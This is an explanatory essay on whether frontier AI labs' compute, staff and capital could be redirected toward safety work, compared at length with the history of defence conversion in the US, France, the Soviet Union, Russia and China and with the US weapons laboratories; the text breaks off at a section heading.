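# Can the capacity of AI labs be redirected, and by whom?

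## What would it mean to redirect an AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. "Frontier" has no fixed technical threshold. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by what the models can do, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. It also warns that such models may bring major risks that are hard to foresee or contain in advance.

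Some researchers therefore want the labs to shift resources from making models more capable to making them safer. The economist Li Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The question of whether anyone could bring about such a shift resembles the question of how to convert arms factories to civilian production. Economists, trade unionists and peace campaigners have asked the latter since the Second World War, and the vocabulary they developed also applies to AI.

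### What a lab consists of

A lab's capacity is its compute, staff, models, tools and capital taken together.

Compute, the processing power of the chips that train and run the models, is Anthropic's largest operating expense. It cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The company rents most of its chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure. Some of the contracts run for as long as twenty years. A lab with commitments like these has to pay for its chips whatever it runs on them.

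The tools include software that few outsiders see. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building a program that assigns each job to the most suitable chips across its suppliers. The models are both a product and a research tool, since labs use their current models to help develop the next ones. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in capital and still had $131 billion of it in October, before it sold shares to the public.

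Staff are harder to count as an asset, because much of what they know exists nowhere else. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, described this problem among weapons makers in *Defense Companies* (1992). It wrote that publications and patents can carry some knowledge out of a company, but that tacit knowledge can be lost when teams break up. Production engineers and shop-floor workers hold this tacit knowledge, it noted, as do laboratory researchers.

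Labs divide their compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Capability research is meant to make models more able, and safety research is meant to make them less likely to cause harm. Most capability research consists of experiments rather than final training runs, which took only a small share of research spending at the three companies that the research group Epoch AI compared. Gan writes the division as x + s + i = 1, where x is the share of compute used for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for serving customers (i stands for inference, the technical name for running a model). Any increase in s has to come out of x or i.

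The chips themselves should be easy to redirect, at least if Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" is accurate. But as Gan points out, Anthropic also warns in the same filing that its infrastructure could end up poorly suited to its needs if those needs change.

### Redirecting, pausing and refusing

Redirection is a lasting shift of a lab's capacity to safer uses. Closing a lab would not qualify, because its people and chips would have no new work or would go to whoever bid for them. A pause alone would not qualify either, because the capacity returns to its old work when the pause ends unless someone has reassigned it in the meantime. But a pause can be combined with redirection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for using the time gained from slower development for safety research.

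When a lab refuses a customer, it changes who receives its output, but it may change nothing else. Anthropic has said that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available. Under those conditions, the chips freed by refusing one contract will probably serve another customer.

A lab whose total compute is growing can expand its safety research without redirecting anything. In the scenario Gan uses, a lab's total compute doubles every six months, so a lab that keeps safety research at 5 percent of the total also doubles its safety compute in that time. An announcement that a lab has doubled its safety work is therefore weak evidence of redirection unless the share also rose.

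It also matters whether the extra safety compute comes from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, capability research keeps its share and, in Gan's model, no new capability is delayed. If it comes from capability research, progress at the frontier slows. Both shifts move capacity to a safer use and fit the definition, but someone who worries mainly about the speed of development would count only the second as redirection.

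### Which uses are safer?

The proposals that come up most often are to redirect a lab toward safety research, defensive work such as finding and fixing software flaws, or applications where a mistake or misuse does little damage, such as translation or searching documents. People disagree over which of these are actually safer.

Defensive work shows the disagreement most clearly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what experts consider urgent, calls for AI tools that favour defenders and speed up the repair of vulnerabilities, including those in critical infrastructure. It also calls for tougher tests of AI's offensive cyber abilities. The two are related because a model that can find a flaw to repair it can also find it for an intruder.

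*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a plan in one developer's safety rules to study how far frontier models could "both enhance and mitigate cyber threats". The developer listed cyber operations as an ability that might call for stronger safeguards, but added that the safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary, for example because similar abilities could serve defence. On that view, cyber defence is a good use of a lab's compute. A sceptic would reply that many organisations are slow to repair their systems, and that until they do, a lab that trains a model to find flaws better has done capability research and called it defence. Which view is right depends largely on who gets the model first and how fast they act on what it finds, so the answer may differ from one release to the next.

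Safety research looks like the least controversial destination for a lab's capacity, but Gan observes that outsiders find it hard to tell from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. For instance, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully reduces the chance of unwanted behaviour and also makes the model a better product.

Slowing capability research can also add risk, at least in theory. Gan divides the risk into a part that accrues for every month people live with models of a given ability and a part that accrues with every gain in ability. Slower research spreads the same gains over more months, which raises the first part and leaves the second unchanged, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends on how much the extra knowledge reduces it, and nobody has measured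 that.

Few people object to low-risk applications such as a translation service, but the revenue from them can pay for the next frontier model. Anthropic takes in a little over two dollars for every dollar it spends on compute, and Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI.

### Conversion, reconversion and diversification

Writers on the arms industry use "conversion" to mean moving people, plant and knowledge from military to civilian work. In *Defence conversion*, a history of the field, von Boemcken (2017) draws out two conditions. First, the military side has to shrink, so a company that starts selling civilian goods while making as many weapons as before has not converted. Second, the freed resources have to be put to some useful purpose, so closing a weapons factory and dismissing its workers does not count either.

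A company that keeps its weapons business and adds a civilian one has diversified, often by buying another company. The Office of Technology Assessment described defence companies that bought firms already successful in commercial markets, so the parent did not have to learn unfamiliar marketing and management. A lab that opens a large safety department while continuing capability research at full strength has done something similar. The department may do valuable work, but the lab has not met the conversion writers' standard, because its dangerous activity has not shrunk.

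Reconversion is a firm's return to the civilian products it made before a war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Call to Conversion* cites Kenneth Adelman and Norman Augustine's point that the American demobilisation after 1945, which many people cite as the model of conversion, was really reconversion, which is easier. The firms already knew how to make and sell the products they went back to. OpenAI and Anthropic have no earlier line of business to return to, so the postwar success may be weak evidence about their prospects.

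Von Boemcken distinguishes internal, or plant-level, conversion, in which the same factory and workforce switch to a new product, from external conversion, in which workers move to a different factory or company. A lab that reassigns a team from training models to testing them makes an internal change. A researcher who resigns and joins a safety institute makes an external one, and the lab can hire a replacement the next week.

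### Success for whom?

Whether a conversion counts as a success depends heavily on what one measures. Goldman and Kapstein, in *Economic Conversion in Perspective*, judged that attempts to convert individual plants had generally failed, even though the American economy as a whole moved from war to peace after 1945. They concluded that governments should focus on moving labour and capital to their most productive uses and should not promise that particular plants would survive.

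That advice suits a finance ministry better than a machinist. A company can find a civilian product and still have no work for most of its employees. Boeing-Vertol, a Philadelphia manufacturer, employed 13,000 people at the height of the Vietnam War but only 550 on its later mass-transit project, according to Markusen and Hill's *Converting the Cold War Economy* (1992). Von Boemcken notes that workers may want conversion to keep their jobs, while executives expect higher margins from dismissing them.

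Redirection can also succeed more with some resources than with others. In *Success and Failure in Defense Conversion in the \`Long Decade of Disarmament'*, Brzoska (2007) reviewed the evidence separately for government spending, research facilities, factories, personnel, land and equipment. The five parts of a lab's capacity could be assessed separately in the same way, since chips may be easier to redirect than people, or the other way round.

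In AI, redirection can apply to a team, a company, its staff or the whole industry. Suppose one lab stops competing at the frontier and turns to safety research, and a rival takes its place within a year. The lab has redirected itself, but the public faces much the same danger, perhaps with a less careful company in the lead. Since the purpose of redirection is to reduce a public risk, the industry level matters most, though no single lab controls it.

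### Why compare AI labs with arms makers?

Arms makers, like frontier labs, hired people with scarce skills to make a dangerous product. According to Markusen and Hill, the aerospace, communications and electronics industries that the Pentagon built up employed a disproportionate share of America's scientists and engineers. In the 1980s, coalitions of workers, trade unionists, local activists and some middle managers looked for alternative products that several American plants and shipyards could make.

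AI labs resemble defence contractors less closely when it comes to customers. An American defence contractor had a single customer for its military work, the Department of Defense, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that skill at satisfying that customer gave a company no advantage in ordinary markets. OpenAI serves around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and in 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between serving them and research. But labs also depend on a few powerful partners. Forlini describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers, investors, customers and competitors of Anthropic all at once.

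A more serious difference is demand. Much of the conversion literature responded to government cuts in weapons purchases that had already left factories without enough work. Von Boemcken observes that firms and towns in that position will probably choose conversion only if it promises a better return than the alternatives, such as selling weapons abroad or closing down. Frontier labs in 2026, by contrast, have more demand than they can meet.

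Redirecting a lab is therefore closer to what a smaller, more political strand of the same literature proposed, which was conversion while military budgets were still rising. Its best-known figure, the Columbia engineering professor Seymour Melman, thought the push for conversion would not come from inside the arms economy, because officials, officers, managers and workers all had a stake in it. On this view, the remedy was to make the change benefit the people who stood to lose by it.

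### Who might redirect a lab?

Leaders decide what runs on the chips, and Anthropic's seven co-founders will also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Employees do the work and can refuse it, organise or leave, and those at Anthropic will receive a special class of shares with a vote on a limited set of matters. Governments buy the labs' products and write the rules they operate under. Those rules could one day require labs to devote a minimum share of compute to safety research, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed. Investors supply the capital, and boards oversee the leaders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially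 disinterested trustees, has the authority to elect most of those directors.

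## What happened when arms makers turned to civilian production?

The case in this history most like that of a frontier lab in 2026 is the American car industry in 1940, which converted in the opposite direction, from civilian goods to weapons. Its sales were booming, and it had little wish to give them up for government work. Within two years nearly all of it was making war goods.

### The car industry goes to war, 1940 to 1945

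The auto industry employed about 516,000 people in 1940 and sold 3.7 million vehicles. It had made no military equipment before 1939. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) describes how President Franklin Roosevelt first tried to persuade the industry to make weapons. He gave the job to William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, who served on an advisory commission and then, from January 1941, headed the Office of Production Management. Neither body had the power to compel a company to do anything.

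The carmakers had reasons to hold back. Sales had only recently recovered from the Depression, and defence work would require new tools, new plants and retrained workers, most of which would be of little use to them after the war. In 1940 they consumed more steel, rubber, plate glass, nickel and lead than any other civilian industry, while only 8 percent of their workforce had moved to defence production.

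In April 1941 Knudsen asked the companies to cut car production by about a fifth for six months, starting in August. They largely agreed, but the cut was measured against the record output of the previous twelve months, so they lost few sales. A rival agency thought this far too weak and announced a 50 percent cut without consulting Knudsen's staff. After a long argument, Knudsen imposed a compulsory cut of 43 percent for the year to July 1942. His office had avoided harsher measures because it feared that car workers would lose their jobs before the defence contracts arrived.

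After the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Roosevelt gained wartime powers, which he used in January to set up the War Production Board. At its first meeting, the board ruled that carmakers must stop building passenger cars once they had filled their January quotas. Defence work in the industry grew by 46 percent in the next two months. By July 1942, Wanek reports, 95.1 percent of the industry was on defence production.

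The ban was one of several reasons carmakers switched to weapons. Pearl Harbor had changed public opinion, and Roosevelt was asking Congress for 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks, so a company that stopped making cars had a ready buyer for weapons. The government paid for many of the new plants, and from 1943 it allotted scarce materials according to military need. Some manufacturers also had practice, because before the war the army had placed small "educational orders", contracts meant to teach a company how to mass-produce a weapon. Winchester estimated that one of these let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner. Still, most of these pressures had been building since 1940, and the companies kept making cars until someone with the authority to stop them did so.

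The return to civilian production was also contentious. In July 1944 Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, proposed letting firms test civilian models and retool for peacetime. The armed services thought this premature, and the head of the War Manpower Commission feared that workers would stay in places that already had too many. Nelson won approval for a staggered version of his plan, but the government suspended it after German resistance stiffened that winter. The board lifted most of its restrictions soon after Japan surrendered.

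### The return to peace, 1945 to 1947

American defence spending reached almost 40 percent of GDP in 1944. Between 1945 and 1947, according to Goldman and Kapstein, eleven million people left the armed services, two million left civilian jobs with the military, and defence-related employment in industry fell by about ten million.

This caused surprisingly little recession. Households had savings from the war years and had been waiting since the Depression to buy things. The G.I. Bill helped former servicemen buy homes. Countries that had to rebuild bought American exports, and American taxpayers financed much of this trade after the Marshall Plan began in 1948. Former servicemen found work quickly, though they often displaced the women and minority workers who had held many of the manufacturing jobs during the war.

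The government's attempt to convert individual plants went much worse. James Byrnes, one of Roosevelt's closest advisers, had led a conversion taskforce since 1943. It sent teams of engineers to defence plants across the country to work out what each could make in peacetime. By 1949 officials had abandoned the studies and judged this part of the programme a failure. Many wartime defence firms had closed, and some of their machine tools had been dumped in the ocean.

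The carmakers, by contrast, only had to go back to making cars. They had put their tooling in storage after Pearl Harbor and had it running again within weeks of the war's end. Their first postwar cars were pre-war designs. Goldman and Kapstein call them 1939 products, while the Office of Technology Assessment, in *Defense Companies*, calls them 1942 models.

Aircraft companies that had grown on military orders had to look harder for products to sell, and *The Jetmakers*, a history of the industry, lists some of what they tried. Convair made kitchen ranges, freezers, buses and a flying car, and lost a lot of money. Fairchild made radio cabinets, small boats and four-wheeled pedal vehicles for a toy company, with unsatisfactory results. Curtiss-Wright made a small profit from photographic equipment, metals and clutches.

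Grumman did better by staying close to the work it already knew. It used its spare capacity for working aluminium to make canoes and the bodies of large delivery trucks. The truck-body business was still the largest American producer of its kind in the early 1990s. A related subsidiary won a contract in 1986 to build 99,150 mail vans for the Postal Service, and had sales of $391 million in 1990. By then the subsidiary had very little to do with the company's aircraft business.

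### After Korea and Vietnam

The Cold War turned arms making into a permanent business, and when orders fell after the wars in Korea and Vietnam, firms had fewer pre-war products to go back to. Goldman and Kapstein write that defence firms sold or closed the vast majority of their new non-defence businesses within five years of entering them. This is the most quoted finding about the period, but their source is testimony that Kapstein gave to Congress in 1992, so it is not an independent count.

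Other evidence also suggests that conversion usually failed, though some of it is opinion. Bergstrom's *Reevaluating U.S. Defense Conversion Assistance to Russia* cites two reviews by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, from 1966 and 1990, which both found failures much easier to locate than successes. The 1990 review reported that contractors considered about 85 percent of conversion projects doomed, though contractors hoping for more weapons orders had some reason to say so. A study for General Dynamics found that 80 percent of the commercial businesses that defence contractors bought were unprofitable.

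#### Rail cars and buses

Boeing Vertol, a helicopter maker near Philadelphia, began work on light rail vehicles when military orders for its Chinook helicopter declined around 1970. The plan looked sensible because forecasters expected American cities to buy about 2,000 of these vehicles during the decade, and the federal transit agency, which paid 80 percent of cities' capital costs, wanted a standard design that one manufacturer could build in volume. Boeing helped write the specification and won the first orders, from Boston and San Francisco, in 1973.

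Boeing then agreed to a delivery schedule that left no time to test the design properly. Boston put the first cars into service in January 1977, and within weeks the brakes and other major parts were having problems. Boeing made more than 65 design changes in the first year and eventually settled with the city without delivering the last 40 cars. It lost tens of millions of dollars on the contract.

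*Defense Companies* describes the modified San Francisco cars as reliable, but *Railway Gazette* reports that both cities struggled to keep enough of the later cars in service. A separate order of 200 cars for Chicago's elevated railway, which did allow a long testing period, went well. By then military orders were recovering, and the federal agency was backing away from a national standard, so each city could demand its own design. Boeing left the business at the end of the 1970s.

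The transit work was real conversion for the few workers it employed. At least three-quarters of its engineers and nearly all its production workers had come from the helicopter side. But the transit work was small compared with the Chinook plant, which still employed 4,300 people in the mid-1970s.

Rohr Industries, a California maker of aircraft engine housings, had moved into transit earlier and for a different reason. Its new president wanted the company to meet human needs. Rohr bid below its expected costs to supply cars for San Francisco's new BART system because it wanted to get established. It won that contract, for 450 cars, in 1969 and another for 300 cars in Washington three years later. It delivered the cars late, and faults in the brakes and doors persisted after long modification. Rohr quit the rail car business in 1976.

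Two years later Rohr sold its bus company, Flxible, to Grumman, which was worried about future orders for its F-14 fighter. Since Grumman used none of its own workers or equipment in the business, this was diversification. Rohr had designed the new bus, the 870, which had a light undercarriage. The transit agency had offered manufacturers $3 a bus for every pound of weight they cut, according to Time magazine, and more than 30 cities placed orders. Then the frame over the rear axle of a New York bus snapped. Inspections found that four major components were likely to crack, and Grumman had to refit some 2,900 buses. Its engineers had tested the design with a computer analysis and on a punishing test track, as an aerospace company would, but had hardly driven it on city streets with potholes. Grumman sold the business in 1983.

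#### Ventures that partly worked

These stories led defence executives to associate conversion with failure, but *Defense Companies* also records some ventures that did better. The General Electric division that built heat shields for nuclear missiles entered several civilian fields, and military work fell from all of its business in 1967 to half in 1980. The division's factory-built houses lost their American market when the government repealed a housing subsidy in 1973, but a joint venture with a Japanese partner sold 450 of them to Saudi Arabia and made GE $6 million.

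Ingalls Shipbuilding in Mississippi turned to ship repair and offshore drilling rigs in the late 1970s, as two large navy contracts were coming to an end. It won a tenth of the rig market and kept several thousand people in work, but its total employment fell from 25,000 to 12,000. GE's division and Ingalls both went back to weapons when Ronald Reagan's military build-up began in the 1980s. His administration also roughly halved federal subsidies for mass transit between 1981 and 1988, so the civilian market was shrinking as the military one grew.

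A company can do well in civilian markets while its defence workers lose their jobs, as happened at Raytheon, a missile and radar maker in Massachusetts. Raytheon bought makers of kitchen appliances and light aircraft, among others, until nearly half its sales were non-military. One of the appliance makers developed an affordable household version of Raytheon's microwave oven, which had come out of its wartime radar work. But Raytheon kept its civilian and military businesses separate, and as the Vietnam War wound down it dismissed 8,000 people, most of them from defence plants around Boston.

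Engineers occasionally took the technology with them when they left. In 1969 six engineers quit a GE laboratory with 20 of its workers and bought the patent on a device that detected submarines by their exhaust smoke. GE had declined to develop it for monitoring air pollution. Their company, Environment One, had sales of $12 million a year in the early 1990s. Such firms could put military inventions to civilian use without changing the company their founders had left.

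### French shipyards in the 1960s

After the Algerian War ended in 1962, France had to find other uses for many of its naval shipyards. Conversion went better on the Mediterranean coast than in Brittany, although the Breton yards had looked easier to convert on technical grounds. By the middle of the decade, some of the Mediterranean yards had become marinas or were repairing yachts, and workers who left found jobs in tourism. In Brittany, the regional economy was in a slump, the state spent much more than it had planned, and the programme had failed by the late 1960s.

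Goldman and Kapstein use the comparison to argue that local growth matters more than how suitable the plant is. The comparison is helpful because the same government was dealing with the same kind of yard in both places. However, they take it from a single French book published in 1970 and give no figures for jobs or output. Part of the Mediterranean success was also that workers left shipbuilding altogether, which helped them but did not convert a shipyard.

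### Konversiya in the Soviet Union and Russia

The Soviet Union had much more to convert. Bergstrom gives estimates that the defence industry at its height had between 2,000 and 4,000 factories and research centres and employed between 6.5 million and 14 million people. Nikita Khrushchev had tried to shrink the military earlier. In 1960 he decided to cut the armed forces by 1.3 million men, but he met heavy resistance and had to pull back. The military sided with his opponents when they removed him in 1964.

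Mikhail Gorbachev began the policy of *konversiya* (conversion) in 1987, the year he agreed with the United States to eliminate medium-range missiles. Cuts in the defence budget followed. The government assigned more civilian production to the military factories, hoping to fill empty shops and reduce imports.

Goldman and Kapstein report that about 40 percent of the Soviet military industry's output was already civilian in 1989, and that plants that mainly served the military made 95 percent of the country's refrigerators. This experience had put managers off civilian work, because they had seen that it brought lower pay, worse materials and less prestige, and that the products were bulky and poor. Under *konversiya* (conversion), which some took to calling *konvulsiya* (convulsion), they also had to work out for themselves what to make, where to buy materials and how to pay for new production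 lines, because the planning system that used to decide these things was collapsing.

Russia's defence industry collapsed after 1991. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin's government cut spending on arms procurement by 68 percent as part of its "shock therapy", a rapid move to market prices and private ownership. Officials estimated that conversion would cost $150 billion, which Bergstrom puts at twice Russia's GDP that year. The state often failed to pay even for the weapons it ordered. By 1997 defence production was at 13 percent of its 1991 level. Civilian production, including that of the defence plants, also fell, to 37 percent of its 1991 level by 1998.

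The civilian share of a factory's output is a common measure of conversion, but it can be misleading because it can rise while civilian production falls. If civilian goods made up 40 percent of a factory's output in 1991 and its production then followed these two averages, their share would have risen to about 65 percent by the late 1990s, while the factory would have been making little more than a third as many of them as before.

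Some plants made civilian goods such as pressure cookers and children's sleds, and one of the largest military producers in St Petersburg joined with Gillette to make razor blades. Groups of employees also set up private companies using technology from their old jobs, and several became quite profitable. But most of the industry seems to have waited for better times. It still employed between 2.5 and 3 million people in 2009, and arms exports reached a post-Soviet record of $15.2 billion in 2012.

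The United States paid for a small amount of Russian conversion, partly to keep weapons specialists from selling their skills abroad. This was separate from its programmes for nuclear weapons laboratories. One of the first four projects paired a leading designer of missiles and space rockets with the lowest bidder, the Double Cola Company of Tennessee, to bottle soft drinks, but the two sides never reached agreement. Another struggled at first but became a successful maker of hearing aids. A later investment fund spent $32.6 million of its $66.7 million on management, including fees at a Moscow country club.

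Across the former Soviet Union, the Pentagon spent about $88 million on conversion and created nearly 4,000 jobs. Of 34 projects, 12 succeeded at least initially, 19 failed, and the outcome of the other three is unknown. Bergstrom notes that this is better than the 15 percent success rate American contractors expected at home, but the comparison does not show that conversion was easier in Russia. The 15 percent was the contractors' guess about projects in general, while the Russian figure covers projects that a government chose and paid for.

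### China from 1979

China's leaders converted arms factories more slowly, and while the economy was growing. From 1979 Deng Xiaoping's government reduced weapons orders and told military factories to find civilian products to make. According to official figures, civilian goods rose from about 8 percent of these factories' output in 1979 to close to 80 percent by the mid-1990s. Munitions plants in Chongqing, for example, became large producers of motorcycles and small vans, which few Chinese households or businesses yet owned.

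The rise in the civilian share partly reflects the fall in weapons orders, as it would have in Russia, but in China the output of civilian goods also grew enormously. Many of the factories, however, were in remote mountain areas, where Mao Zedong's government had put them to be safe from attack, and a good number lost money and depended on state loans. The military production lines also remained available. Beijing wanted the civilian work to support the arms industry, and it later put much more money into modernising its weapons. By the stricter definition of conversion, in which the military side has to shrink permanently, China's record is weaker than its output figures suggest.

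### The American programmes of the 1990s

When the Cold War ended, most large American contractors did not try to convert. General Dynamics chose to concentrate on weapons and get smaller. According to *Defense Companies*, its workforce fell from 105,400 in 1987 to 85,000 in 1991, and the company planned to reduce it to 63,000 by the end of 1994. In 1991 it gave about 25 senior executives bonuses of roughly three times their annual base pay, under a scheme tied to the share price. Its board later dropped the scheme.

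Greg Bischak, an economist who campaigned for conversion, estimated in Foreign Policy In Focus that more than 2.6 million defence-related jobs disappeared in the United States between 1987 and 1997. Bill Clinton took office in 1993 promising to plan for these workers, and over the next five years his administration spent $16.5 billion on programmes it called conversion.

By Bischak's account, $6.8 billion of the conversion money went to defence technology, and only 12 percent of that had any real conversion benefit. About $4.8 billion went to new high-tech industries and $3.4 billion to people leaving the armed forces, which left nearly $1.4 billion for defence workers and their communities. The spending on workers and communities worked fairly well. Local groups with federal help turned closed bases into airports, schools and industrial parks. In the same years, 80 percent of the $81 billion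 saved on defence went to reducing the federal deficit.

#### The Technology Reinvestment Project

The best-known programme was the Technology Reinvestment Project, which gave grants for technologies with both military and commercial uses. Clinton called it "Operation Restore Jobs", but its designers never thought of it as a jobs programme, according to *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, Jay Stowsky's 1997 assessment in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They wanted the military to get commercial technology sooner and more cheaply, and they put the Pentagon's advanced research agency in charge.

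The rules were strict for a scheme of this kind, requiring companies to apply in teams, pay at least half the cost and show that the technology could survive commercially within five years without further federal money. Even so, GAO, the audit office of Congress, recorded 2,800 proposals worth $8 billion competing for $481 million in the first round. Grants averaged about $5.8 million. One project was developing an engine component that could make tanks harder to detect with infrared sensors and also make city buses cleaner.

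Pressure to serve the military grew quickly. *Technology Reinvestment Project* (Cooper 1995), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that of eleven randomly chosen projects GAO examined, six aimed directly at military needs and five had an indirect link. One of the five was meant to keep explosives specialists in work by developing tools to rescue people trapped in crashed cars. The company sold metal cutters to fire departments, but it dropped the explosive technology from one of its products, and the Pentagon's research agency reduced the grant. For the military, the project had lost part of its purpose, but it had also produced a civilian product with paying customers, as a supporter of conversion would have wanted.

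Congress then required that representatives of the armed services make up a majority of the selection panels, and that the Pentagon report the military need behind every new award. The project ended in 1996 and was replaced by a smaller programme with a more clearly military purpose. Foreign Policy In Focus judged that only a fifth of the $1.4 billion spent on the two had served conversion. SSTI's *TRP Review Finds Benefits* reported that a later Pentagon review of 112 of the project's 133 technology developments was more favourable, but the Pentagon was assessing its own programme. By then, the aim of replacing lost defence jobs had largely disappeared.

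#### Mergers and jobs

While these grants were going out, the Pentagon was helping contractors merge. It expected larger companies to be cheaper suppliers, and it paid part of the cost of combining them. By Bischak's count, these subsidies had reached $1.8 billion, more than the government spent on the Technology Reinvestment Project and its successor. Between 1984 and 1998, 51 separate companies became five large aerospace and electronics suppliers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry*. A defender of the mergers told the magazine that the real choice was between ten weak competitors and two strong ones. Bischak thought the subsidies had locked some companies into military work.

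Ann Markusen, the economist who had studied conversion in Philadelphia and elsewhere, agreed with him about the mergers but was less gloomy about the companies. In The American Prospect in 1997, she argued that considerable conversion had taken place, mostly without federal help. Most firms had reduced their dependence on defence and sold more to civilian customers. Many had learned to control costs and had hired people who knew how to market.

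Their workers gained much less. Markusen's figures for 1989 to 1994 show that jobs fell much faster than sales at several of the largest contractors:

| Company | Change in sales, after inflation | Change in workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Northrop | −5% | −27% |
| McDonnell Douglas | −2% | −49% |
| Rockwell | −11% | −34% |
| Lockheed Martin | +34% | almost −10% |

Some of these jobs moved to subcontractors or to countries that had bought American weapons on condition that part of the production took place there. Others disappeared because the companies had become more productive. Companies that did well in civilian markets also made deep cuts. Hughes Electronics, among the most successful, reduced the defence share of its business from 75 percent in 1990 to 40 percent in 1995, partly by selling home satellite dishes, and laid off more than 14,000 people while doing so.

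## What happened when weapons laboratories looked for civilian work?

American carmakers simulate crashes with software that scientists at weapons laboratories first wrote to model nuclear explosions, but the laboratories themselves still work on weapons. A research laboratory ought to be easier to convert than a factory, because its main assets, like those of an AI lab, are skilled people and expensive equipment, which can serve more than one purpose.

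The US Department of Energy owned the three weapons laboratories and hired contractors to run them. Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos designed nuclear warheads, and Sandia engineered the weapons that carried them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Defense Conversion* (1993) put the laboratories' combined operating budgets at $3.4 billion a year and their regular staff at more than 24,000.

By 1993 the weapons laboratories had stopped designing new nuclear weapons, but their total funding, after inflation, was almost the same as in 1988. Part of the weapons budget had moved to other work. Of roughly $2 billion in nuclear defence money, about $1.1 billion paid for clearly military activities. More than $400 million went to dismantling warheads, keeping the remaining ones safe and stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Another $350 million or so went to environmental restoration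 and waste management, mostly to clean up after fifty years of weapons production, and $84 million went to joint projects with industry.

### Earlier changes of direction

Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which had produced uranium for the wartime bomb project, tried to diversify a generation earlier. Its director, Alvin Weinberg, began looking for other work and sponsors in 1955, according to a chapter of the same study, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Weapons Laboratories*. He held seminars with senior staff to find large, long-term national problems that had little appeal for private companies. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the laboratory's only funder, approved the plan in 1960, and Oak Ridge went into desalination, civil defence, large-scale biology and environmental research.

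By 1974 other agencies supplied 15 percent of the laboratory's money. None of them paid as generously as the commission or gave the laboratory as much freedom to run itself, and each big programme eventually shrank to small projects. Biology suffered because the National Institutes of Health already had its own laboratories in the field and took the work back when budgets tightened.

The weapons laboratories took on more civilian work when a president funded it. Jimmy Carter's administration put substantial money into solar power, energy conservation and cleaner coal in the late 1970s, and by 1980 defence made up only about half of the budget at Los Alamos, 60 percent at Livermore and 70 percent at Sandia. Ronald Reagan then cut the energy programmes and expanded weapons research, and by the late 1980s the defence share was back above three-quarters at all three. The laboratories' staff and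 equipment could do either kind of work, and federal funding determined which they did.

### Cooperative agreements with industry

In the 1980s Congress passed laws directing federal laboratories to share their technology with business. The results were meagre. In 1989 the Department of Energy's laboratories had about $5 billion in funding and together earned around $900,000 in royalties. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with a research budget of about $800 million, earned between $4 million and $16 million a year in the early 1990s. The comparison is a little unfair to the laboratories, because the university could license an invention to the first company that asked, while most government agencies felt obliged to give every interested company a chance.

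In 1989 Congress allowed the contractor-run laboratories to sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). Under a CRADA, a laboratory and a company work on a project together and usually share the cost. The company can pay for some of the laboratory's work, but the laboratory cannot pay the company. Many firms preferred CRADAs to buying licences, because most of the laboratories' technology needed a lot of development before anyone could sell it.

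#### From first meeting to signature

To set up an agreement, researchers from the two sides first met and worked out a project, which often took half a year or more. They then had to wait for the department's weapons office, Defense Programs, to issue a call for proposals. Five technical teams, drawn from the three weapons laboratories and a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, reviewed the proposals. A board of the four sites' technology transfer directors ranked them, and Defense Programs made the final choice.

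Only then could the laboratory and the company write a joint work statement, which set out who would do what, and negotiate the CRADA itself, the legal contract. A department field office had to approve both. Defense Programs hoped to cut the formal process to four months, but in early 1993 it still took six to eight months or more, on top of the time the researchers had spent defining the project.

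Agreements at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, often took a few weeks, because its parent department let laboratory directors sign most of them. The Department of Energy kept control of its agreements partly because they involved much more money, and because Defense Programs wanted them to form a strategy in fields such as chipmaking and car technology. Officials also told GAO that the department had a tradition of keeping outsiders away from secret weapons work, and that they were worried about past criticism, some of it from GAO, of how the department supervised its contractors.

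#### The money

Congress set aside $20 million of weapons research money for these projects in 1991, $50 million in 1992 and $141 million in 1993. Companies asked for far more than this. A call in June 1992 brought in 398 proposals, and Defense Programs eventually funded 61 of them. Those 61 cost it $40 million in the first year, which the companies matched. By the next call, about half of the 1993 money was committed to earlier projects.

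The case of General Motors shows that strong interest could lead to few agreements. In January 1992 the company invited laboratory staff to its technical centre in Michigan to meet hundreds of its engineers and scientists. The meeting produced more than 200 ideas for joint projects, which the company cut to about 25 formal proposals. It had signed no agreements by the end of 1992 and nine by April 1993.

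In principle the laboratories could have paid for such projects from their ordinary research budgets, and Congress urged them to. But managers divided those budgets at the start of each year, and a leader who wanted to change a project to suit a company needed approval from both the laboratory and headquarters.

The Office of Technology Assessment treated the rush of proposals as a reason to keep funding the programme for a few years, until someone could measure its results. That seems about right, because a company that applies for a project at half price has shown interest, but not that the project will produce anything useful.

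#### Disputes over terms

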